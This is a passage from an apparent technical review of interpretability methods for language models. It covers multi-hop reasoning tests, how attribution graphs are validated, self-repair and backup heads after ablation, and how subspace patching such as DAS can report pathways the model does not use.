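Behavioural tests address the same problem without examining the model's internals. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a set of two-step questions that a model can't easily answer from a memorised link, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data, and removed cases that a model might get right by guessing. The Dallas question would almost certainly fail this filter, because many texts mention both Dallas and Austin.

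The results depended heavily on the middle step. Latent composability measures how often a model combines two facts it knows without writing out the step between them. The best models reached 80% when the middle step was a country, but the figure was 5% when it was a year. So a two-step route on the Dallas prompt is believable, but it would be a mistake to expect the same route for every pair of facts a model knows.

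Yang and colleagues also found that models formed an internal representation of the middle answer more often on the types of question where they combined facts well. This fits the Texas result, and it comes from questions chosen to rule out the direct route. But *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which later layers often failed to use the middle answer even though the model had retrieved it correctly. An active "Texas" feature could likewise be a by-product, so the swap is stronger evidence that the model uses the feature than its presence is.

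More recent results suggest that training on general text doesn't readily produce two-step reasoning in smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, along with three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The model has to follow the link to give the year. Guessing would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. This makes it harder to assume that a correct answer to a two-step question came from two steps. It doesn't contradict the Dallas case, because these models had to read facts from the prompt instead of recalling them, and they are small by current standards.

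### How much the researchers chose

The case studies tested groups of features, not individual ones. Ameisen and colleagues formed the groups by hand because none of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. As on the acronym prompt, they typically used the range of layers with the largest effect, so the effect sizes are closer to a maximum than to a typical value. They call this validation very coarse because the graphs make predictions about every feature at every layer, while the experiments mostly check the direction of change in whole groups.

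Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't regroup the features to fit the results. But they could still choose the prompts. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

Researchers also chose how strong to make each intervention. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject synonym features at six times their activation on a normal synonym prompt. The output began to change at about four times. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strengths are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. If so, the graph may show the right route but leave out much of what else supports the answer.

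Some of the agreement is also automatic. While attention patterns are frozen, suppressing feature A will almost certainly weaken a feature B that it excites directly, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights between them. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the change in B carries on to feature C and to the answer. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as their most important check.

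### Testing every feature on a prompt

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests that don't depend on hand-picked groups. On 20 sampled prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and measured the change in the model's output probabilities using KL divergence. The feature's influence, which counts both its direct edge to the output and its indirect routes, best predicted the size of this change. The direct edge alone was the second-best predictor, and the feature's activation was the worst of the three.

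This is the clearest evidence that the indirect routes in the graphs carry real information. If those routes were mostly products of the transcoder, adding them to the direct edges should have made the predictions worse. However, KL divergence and influence are both unsigned, so the test can't show whether the graph correctly separates features that help an answer from those that oppose it.

In a similar test on pairs of features, the team ablated each feature over three layers, starting at the layer where it reads the residual stream, and measured the relative change in every later feature. The rank correlation between influence and the size of the change averaged 0.72. In scatter plots for three of the prompts, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

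A correlation of 0.72 makes influence a useful guide to which interventions to try, but its prediction for any single route may still be far off. The figure also combines direct connections, which the experiment is nearly certain to confirm, with longer routes, which it may not confirm. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of three layers was arbitrary.

### Errors that grow with depth

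The remaining test compared the whole substitute model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to both models at a single token position, then ran them forward with their attention patterns frozen. The change was either altering an earlier feature, adding the vector that a feature reads, or adding a random direction. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of the undisturbed run to isolate the effect of the change. They compared the two models' effects by normalised squared error and by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

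One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the predicted effect and the effect in the original model was about 0.8, and the error was about 0.4. If the original effect has length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means the squared error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the prediction's length. Most of the error can therefore come from the direction of the predicted effect rather than its size.

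Further on, the errors compound. The predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, but the predicted size can be catastrophically wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the substitute's fixed normalisation is responsible. Unlike the substitute, the original model rescales its residual stream after a disturbance, which limits how much the effect can grow. Larger transcoders reproduce the model's activations more accurately, but their predicted directions were slightly worse and their predicted sizes were worse still. A closer match to the activations therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a transcoder captures the mechanism better.

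These results look worse than the case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. This may be partly because the case studies are an easier test. A case study succeeds if suppressing a group of features weakens the expected features and changes the answer in a sensible way, while the comparison between models requires the whole pattern of activations to match. A graph could pass the first test and fail the second, in which case it would be less trustworthy about long chains of features than about the next step or two.

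### 36,000 interventions on conversations

In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson published a larger test in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. To keep graphs readable for long conversations, they trained sparse autoencoders on a model's activations averaged over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant), so each feature describes a turn instead of a single token. They compared these features with per-token features and with a nested design that learns both. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with features at four of its layers.

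An edge in their graphs is a gradient estimate of how much a feature in one turn affects a feature in a later layer. To test an edge, they added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature's input. They tested the 40 highest-weight edges in each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions across 300 conversations and three kinds of feature.

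The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge in at least 95% of cases on every graph. The sizes agreed less well. Per-token features had the highest rank correlation between edge weights and measured effects, nested features had the highest linear correlation, and turn-averaged features were weaker on both. All the correlations fell as conversations grew from two turns to six. Der and colleagues attribute this to effects that a gradient can't capture and that build up over longer texts.

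The correlations are hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy, because an edge weight includes the source feature's activation and the intervention doesn't. Two features with the same influence per unit of activation would get different edge weights if one were more active, but adding a vector of length 1 would have the same effect for both. So even a perfect gradient estimate would not produce a perfect correlation.

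The predicted signs were almost all correct, but the team tested only the edges with the highest weights, where an estimate is least likely to have the wrong sign. The test therefore left out any strong edge that the graph wrongly scored near zero. The 36,000 interventions can show that most of the edges with the highest weights are real, but not that the graph found all the strong edges.

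## What happens to the other routes when one is blocked?

An experimenter ablates a component by replacing its output with zeros, an average or a value from another prompt. Every later component then reads an altered residual stream and may produce a different output. The measured change therefore combines the loss of the component's contribution with the response of everything after it. If that response makes up for the loss, the measured change can be small even when the component is important.

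Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separate the two by subtraction:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Ablating a head changes the correct token's logit by Δlogit and the head's own direct contribution to that logit by ΔDE. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes later in the network have restored 0.3 of the lost 0.5.

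Despite the name, the loss can be small without anything repairing the damage. Under redundancy, two routes are already active and either is enough, as in the earlier example min(1, M + B). Route B does what it did before, which is enough without M. A backup route, by contrast, does little while the main route works and more once the main route is blocked. The loss can also be small because the ablation removes an opposing effect. If head A adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to A by subtracting 0.7, ablating A removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over A's role.

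### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues discovered backup behaviour while checking whether they had missed any copies of the Name Mover Heads. They disabled all three known heads at once and, to their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching to the logits with the three heads still disabled. Heads that had contributed little before now contributed the most. The Negative Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now increased it.

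Of the heads that now raised the logit difference, they picked the eight that had an effect of more than 2% and belonged to no other group, and labelled them Backup Name Mover Heads. They call this choice arbitrary. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like Name Mover Heads, two copied both names equally, one favoured the subject's name, and one attended to the second "John" and wrote against that name.

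Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors models that don't depend on any single part.

### The Hydra effect

A team at Google DeepMind tested this guess in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating that layer.

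The researchers expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as its direct effect, because an ablation can also break later components that rely on the missing output. On most prompts and in most layers, the direct effect was larger. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

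Late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted this answer was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

When early layers were ablated, most of the response came from other attention layers, but the MLPs' share grew when later layers were ablated. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. Nearly all of that response came from MLPs that subtracted less, so it mostly reflects the removal of an opposing effect, with only a small contribution from new heads growing.

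The experiment shows that a model can develop compensation without dropout, though dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2. The team also conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness, but did not test this.

### Suppression with nothing left to suppress

Head 10.7's change from harmful to helpful has a more specific explanation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that on ordinary web text this head mainly lowers the logits of words that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the text. It does this by attending to the earlier occurrence. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

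In IOI, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", so head 10.7, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. Without the Name Mover Heads, head 10.7 has much less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads and added up the changes in the contributions of all later heads, the two Negative Name Mover Heads accounted for 39% of the total.

Backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name when the Name Mover Heads are copying it, and they raise the logit of any name they do attend to. Removing the Name Mover Heads therefore makes the backup heads copy more and the negative heads suppress less, and both changes raise the logit of "Mary". It remains unclear what the backup heads detect. Most of them hardly changed when the team edited the signal reaching them to remove only the direction that promotes "Mary" in the output,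 which is the obvious candidate.

The negative heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 fails to suppress a word, the prediction for that word stays strong in the residual stream, and head 11.10 suppresses it more than usual.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

These studies used narrow tasks or ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on general text, using up to a million tokens per model. Because each head matters on only a few tokens, they looked mainly at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

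Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the length of the stream vector. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

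Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, not −0.5. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the lost contribution. The effect on a logit difference is usually smaller, because the normalisation scales up both logits. Attribution graphs freeze the normalisation, so they leave out this change in scale.

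When Rushing and Nanda inserted activations from other text into one head in the last layer of a small model, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens. When they inserted zeros instead, it was above 1 on all of them. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. In their introduction they describe it as a share of the self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect.

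Much of the MLPs' response came from a few neurons that normally oppose the head. On over 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons that did this varied with the prompt. For one head in another model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair serves a function in models. The normalisation result made them more cautious, because an ablation can put the network into a state that no text would produce, and the apparent repair may be a side effect. They suggest freezing the normalisation during an ablation, patching single paths, or avoiding zero ablation.

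They also doubt that backup heads exist to provide backup, because these heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text when nothing is blocked. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, the backup heads started copying names. This is consistent with the idea that several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it removes the signal that triggers it. However, Induction Heads and Previous Token Heads don't seem to be repaired in the same way, so this explanation can't apply to every head.

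A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and because self-repair is incomplete, they still stand out in circuit research. Borderline components are the most likely to be misjudged, since a difference in self-repair can decide whether a researcher includes them in the circuit.

### Which backup heads take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues revisited IOI in 2026 and measured each head's effect in both directions. Restoring the clean output of head 9.9, the strongest Name Mover Head, on the three-name prompts raises the logit difference by 2.575, its PIE. Corrupting the head on the clean prompts (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, its NIE. The NIE minus the PIE is −2.281, the head's interaction with the rest of the model (INT). Head 9.9 ranks first among GPT-2 small's 144 heads by PIE but twelfth by NIE. Head 9.6, another Name Mover Head, has a PIE of 1.085 and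 an NIE of −0.473, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that it harms the task.

Copy suppression probably explains part of this gap. On the clean prompt, the negative heads lower the logit of the name that head 9.9 copies, and corrupting head 9.9 also weakens this suppression. On the three-name prompts, the negative heads have no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so more of head 9.9's contribution reaches the output.

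A negative INT might suggest that a head is redundant with the Name Mover Heads. To check this directly, the team ablated all three Name Mover Heads and measured how much the NIE of each backup head changed:

| Backup head | Behaviour before the knockout | INT | NIE | Change in NIE without the Name Mover Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a Name Mover Head | −0.368 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a Name Mover Head | −0.146 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
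| 9.0 | Like a Name Mover Head | −0.100 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a Name Mover Head | −0.132 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | −0.074 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.015 | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 11.2 | Favours the subject's name | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| 9.7 | Writes against the second "John" | +0.181 | 0.336 | +0.028 |

Head 10.2 behaves as its label implies, with an NIE that rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 barely change, even though they resemble Name Mover Heads and have negative INTs. Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, not by how much it grew, so their rule could include heads that help just as much when the Name Mover Heads are working. But the two studies measured slightly different things. The NIE covers all of a head's routes, so a head's direct contribution could still have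 grown if a later head, such as 11.10, counteracted the increase.

Head 11.2 is the most surprising case. Noising and denoising give almost the same effect for it (INT = 0.002), and both show that it hurts the task. But when the Name Mover Heads are removed, its NIE changes from −0.36 to 0.24, so it helps. Noising and denoising this head alone can't reveal the change, because neither removes the Name Mover Heads.

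The same method shows that some groups of heads depend on others. Removing the S-Inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by head 10.7, whose NIE moves from −1.25 to −0.62. Removing any one of the Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Heads makes each of the four S-Inhibition Heads matter less (36 pairs in all), as one would expect of heads that read the others' output.

### Ablating everything costs less than ablating the circuit

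When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75 on average. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The larger ablation caused a smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Ablating them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Ablating them when the circuit is already ablated raises it by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards "John". This change in their effect, −2.52, is the cross-interaction between the circuit and everything else. Adding it to the two separate losses gives the joint loss, 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68, up to rounding.

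The preferences that remain after ablation explain these numbers. On similar prompts, the intact model favours "Mary" by about 3.6. Ablating every head reduces this preference to nearly zero, because all the heads now carry information about other people. Ablating only the circuit makes the model prefer "John" by about 1.

Knocking out the circuit therefore overstates its contribution, because the loss includes the harm that the other heads do when the circuit is missing. A faithfulness test can't reveal this, because it always keeps the circuit running. The experiment also doesn't identify which of the 118 heads switch from helping to hurting, or why.

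### Why a cause can have no effect when ablated

Ablation relies on a counterfactual definition of causation, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard philosophical objection to this definition to neural networks. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither throw counts as a cause under the definition, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to redundancy between routes.

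Ablating the main route may change the output little, even though that route causes the output in the intact model, because another route then takes over. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of this, which is called preemption. The same thing happens when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it without hers.

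If ablating a component has no effect, that is therefore evidence that the output doesn't depend on the component when the other routes can respond to the ablation. The component may still contribute to the output in the normal run. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know about the backup route, but explaining the model's answer on a particular prompt requires the route that produced it.

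Because networks are continuous, every cause may have at least a small effect. Mueller grants that causes in a network often add up, which makes each one detectable, and in 2024 knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But circuit methods usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, so they can still miss a cause whose effect is weakened. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these methods will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

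As a remedy, Mueller suggests activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active. Like denoising, this finds redundant routes. But restoring a backup head's clean activation won't reveal its role, because the head does very little on the clean prompt. Revealing it requires disabling the main route first, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Ablate each route alone, then both

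With two candidate routes, an experimenter can run the intact model, ablate A, ablate B, and then ablate both. It also helps to record B's own output in the run without A. These are the results for five simple arrangements:

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | B's output before and after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, then 0.5 |
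| A feeds B, and only B reaches the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, then 0 |
| Redundancy: either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Backup: B acts only when A doesn't | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 |
| Opposition: A adds 1, B responds with −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7, then 0 |

Ablating A alone can't distinguish redundancy from a route that does nothing, but ablating A and B together can. Opposition gives a negative loss when B is ablated, because the output improves. Redundancy and backup have the same losses in all three ablations and differ only in the last column.

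Real components can combine several arrangements. In the task where GPT-2 small completes the end year of a war, earlier researchers had described the first few MLPs as a chain, with MLP 3 reading from MLP 2. In a pure chain, the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the joint loss was 0.286 to 0.391 smaller than the sum when MLP 0 was paired with MLP 1, 2 or 3, but 0.134 larger for MLPs 2 and 3. The overlap between MLPs 2 and 3 must therefore outweigh the effect of MLP 3 reading a damaged input.

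Ablating heads in pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three heads is enough for the task, ablating two of them leaves a working head, and performance does not drop. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is manageable, but its 144 heads form 487,344 triples and even more sets of four or more. Wang and colleagues avoided this search by ablating all three Name Mover Heads at once, which they could do only because they already knew what those heads had in common.

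## How can a method report a route the model does not use, or miss one it does?

Self-repair can hide a route that the model uses. A patch can make an unused route look important by giving the model an activation that no prompt would produce. Attribution graphs introduce other errors because they merge some routes and leave out others.

### A direction that works only when someone patches it

Subspace patching changes an activation along one chosen direction and leaves the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

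h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Researchers often find v by optimisation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction until patching along it makes the model behave as if some property of the input had changed. Even if the direction also works on new prompts, the model may not store the property there.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test even though the model never uses it. Their smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units:

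h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network uses only h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero on every input.

We now run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is zero on both inputs. But patching along the diagonal between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output as patching h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determined the size of the patch, and the patch moved h₂ away from zero.

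MLP layers allow many such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so neuron activity can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions, called the null space, without affecting the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the IOI task, using pairs of prompts that differ only in which name comes first. The S-Inhibition Heads signal this order to the Name Mover Heads, and the MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP, but DAS still found a direction in its neurons that seemed to carry the signal:

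| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

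A value of 100% means that the patch removed the average preference for the right name, and a negative value means that the patch strengthened it. The null part of the MLP direction is the part that lies in the null space. Later components together read every direction of the residual stream, so in the residual stream the team defined the null part as the part that the queries of the three Name Mover Heads do not read.

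Without its null part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction isn't evidence that the layer learned anything. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because no skip connection goes around it.

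### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that if patching a direction changes the output, that is a fact about the network, and a good method should find it.

They also argue that the null-part test rejects correct answers. In the small network, both sides agree that h₃ is the faithful direction. But that direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

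That result depends on the remainder's length, which is about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, the remainder gives h = (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h₃ passes. This contradicts a footnote in the reply, which claims that rescaling makes the failure worse. But the unused diagonal now passes too, because the network has a single output and every direction that affects it has the same remainder after rescaling. The small network therefore shows how a dormant route can arise, but not whether the null-part test works. The test has more information to use in GPT-2, where different directions in the MLP can leave different remainders.

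Wu and colleagues also object that the IOI effect is small. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit difference can halve while behaviour stays the same, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the logit difference, even if patching it alone flips few answers.

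Makelov and colleagues had also reported the effect for factual recall, where a patch can make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that DAS was trained and tested on the same pair of facts in that experiment, so it may have learned only to return the other answer. This criticism is fair for factual recall but doesn't apply to IOI, where the test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates.

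When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers and patching in the MLP flipped 4%, close to the original figures. The two sides agree on the measurements but disagree about how to describe them. Wu and colleagues note that the small network can be seen as computing x − x + x. Patching from 1 to 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ changes the output by 4, −4 and 4 respectively. Nothing in linear algebra makes one set of axes more real than another.

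Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP could contain two signals that cancel, but they think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP between two communicating heads. The result with random weights supports them. They also treat heads and MLPs as meaningful units, which rules out some choices of axes. This dispute matters less than it seems for a claim about which components the model uses, because even if the two signals exist, they cancel on normal runs, so the MLP as a whole contributes little to the answer.

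### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposite effect that cancels some of it. In the IOI table, patching the learned direction removes 46.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP increases it by 8%, so patching the rest of the MLP must increase it by roughly 55%.

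The direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole (140.7% versus 123.6%), although it passed the null-part test. An excess means that the reported effect is larger than anything the model itself produces at that point, but as this case shows, it doesn't prove that a route is dormant.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect past the size that swapping the prompts would produce. When they trained DAS to match that size instead, its effect just before the output fell from far above the target to close to it across fourteen models. On CausalGym, a public benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation, so this problem affects published rankings.

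The check takes only one extra patch, but its result depends on which units count as the "whole". In the small network, patching the diagonal and patching all three units both change the output by 4, so comparing them shows no excess. To see the excess, one has to patch h₁ and h₂ together, which does not change the output, just as patching the whole MLP did almost nothing in GPT-2.

### States that no input produces

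Dormant directions are one case of a wider problem, which is that patching can produce activations the model never produces naturally. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching single coordinates eventually leaves the natural region for almost any shape of region. They also measured this divergence in practice for DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of input.

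Divergence is harmless if everything after the patch ignores the unnatural part. It is pernicious, in Grant and colleagues' term, if it switches on a pathway that natural inputs leave off. They illustrate this with three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

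| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

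Both patches produce the expected answer, so a researcher who looked only at the output would count both as successes. In case 1, the answer comes from u₃, which no natural example activates. In case 2, it comes from u₁, which natural examples of class A also use.

A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In a longer version of the example, u₃ slightly raises the score of a third class, C. Class A still scores highest in most contexts, but C scores highest in a context that already somewhat favours it. Researchers can't test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

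As a remedy, they also trained DAS with a penalty for patched activations that diverge from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering DAS's accuracy. They warned that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is reduced. They had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence, partly because the distinction depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

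### Planting a hidden pathway to see who finds it

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, worked around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The units in these pathways stay at zero on every test prompt, so they don't change the model's normal answers. If an intervention succeeds but the answer flips when the experimenters switch the pathway off, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

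On a task about gendered pronouns, measuring how far patched activations lie from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting wrong-mechanism successes in all four models, because those successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one.

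A better check clamps each later MLP neuron, after the patch, to the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. Given one patch that succeeded through the wrong mechanism and one that succeeded through the right one, the check ranked them correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the planted pathway drove single neurons out of range. This is partly automatic, since clamping nearly switches off some of the planted pathways. When the pathway worked through an unusual combination of neurons, each within its normal range, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

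DAS was especially prone to finding the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through them. Nothing in the optimisation favours the model's own mechanism if another direction changes the answer more easily. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity after the patch cut this share from nearly all successes to under 5%.

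Liu and Chen then applied the clamping check to unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was a version of DAS that they prevented from using the most important directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the check flagged 49 of its 154 successes on subject-verb agreement. The low rate for standard interventions suggests that they rarely rely on dormant neurons or neurons driven too hard. The check is weak evidence about unusual combinations, because it caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways of that kind.

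### One edge in place of a chain

An attribution graph can show the steps of a computation in a different order from the model's, even when every activation matches the model's. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder also collapsed the Copenhagen chain described earlier.

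Training encourages this shortening. A cross-layer transcoder must reproduce the output of every MLP with few active features, and the penalty on each feature levels off as the feature's total output grows. One feature that writes to four layers can therefore incur a smaller penalty than four features that write to one layer each.

Suppose an early MLP writes 1 in some direction of the residual stream, and each of the next three MLPs adds a copy of the value already there. They add 1, 2 and 4, bringing the total to 8. A single cross-layer feature can write 1, 1, 2 and 4 at the same four layers, and the graph then shows one direct edge worth 8. The two accounts agree on every normal run, so we can't distinguish them by using more training text.

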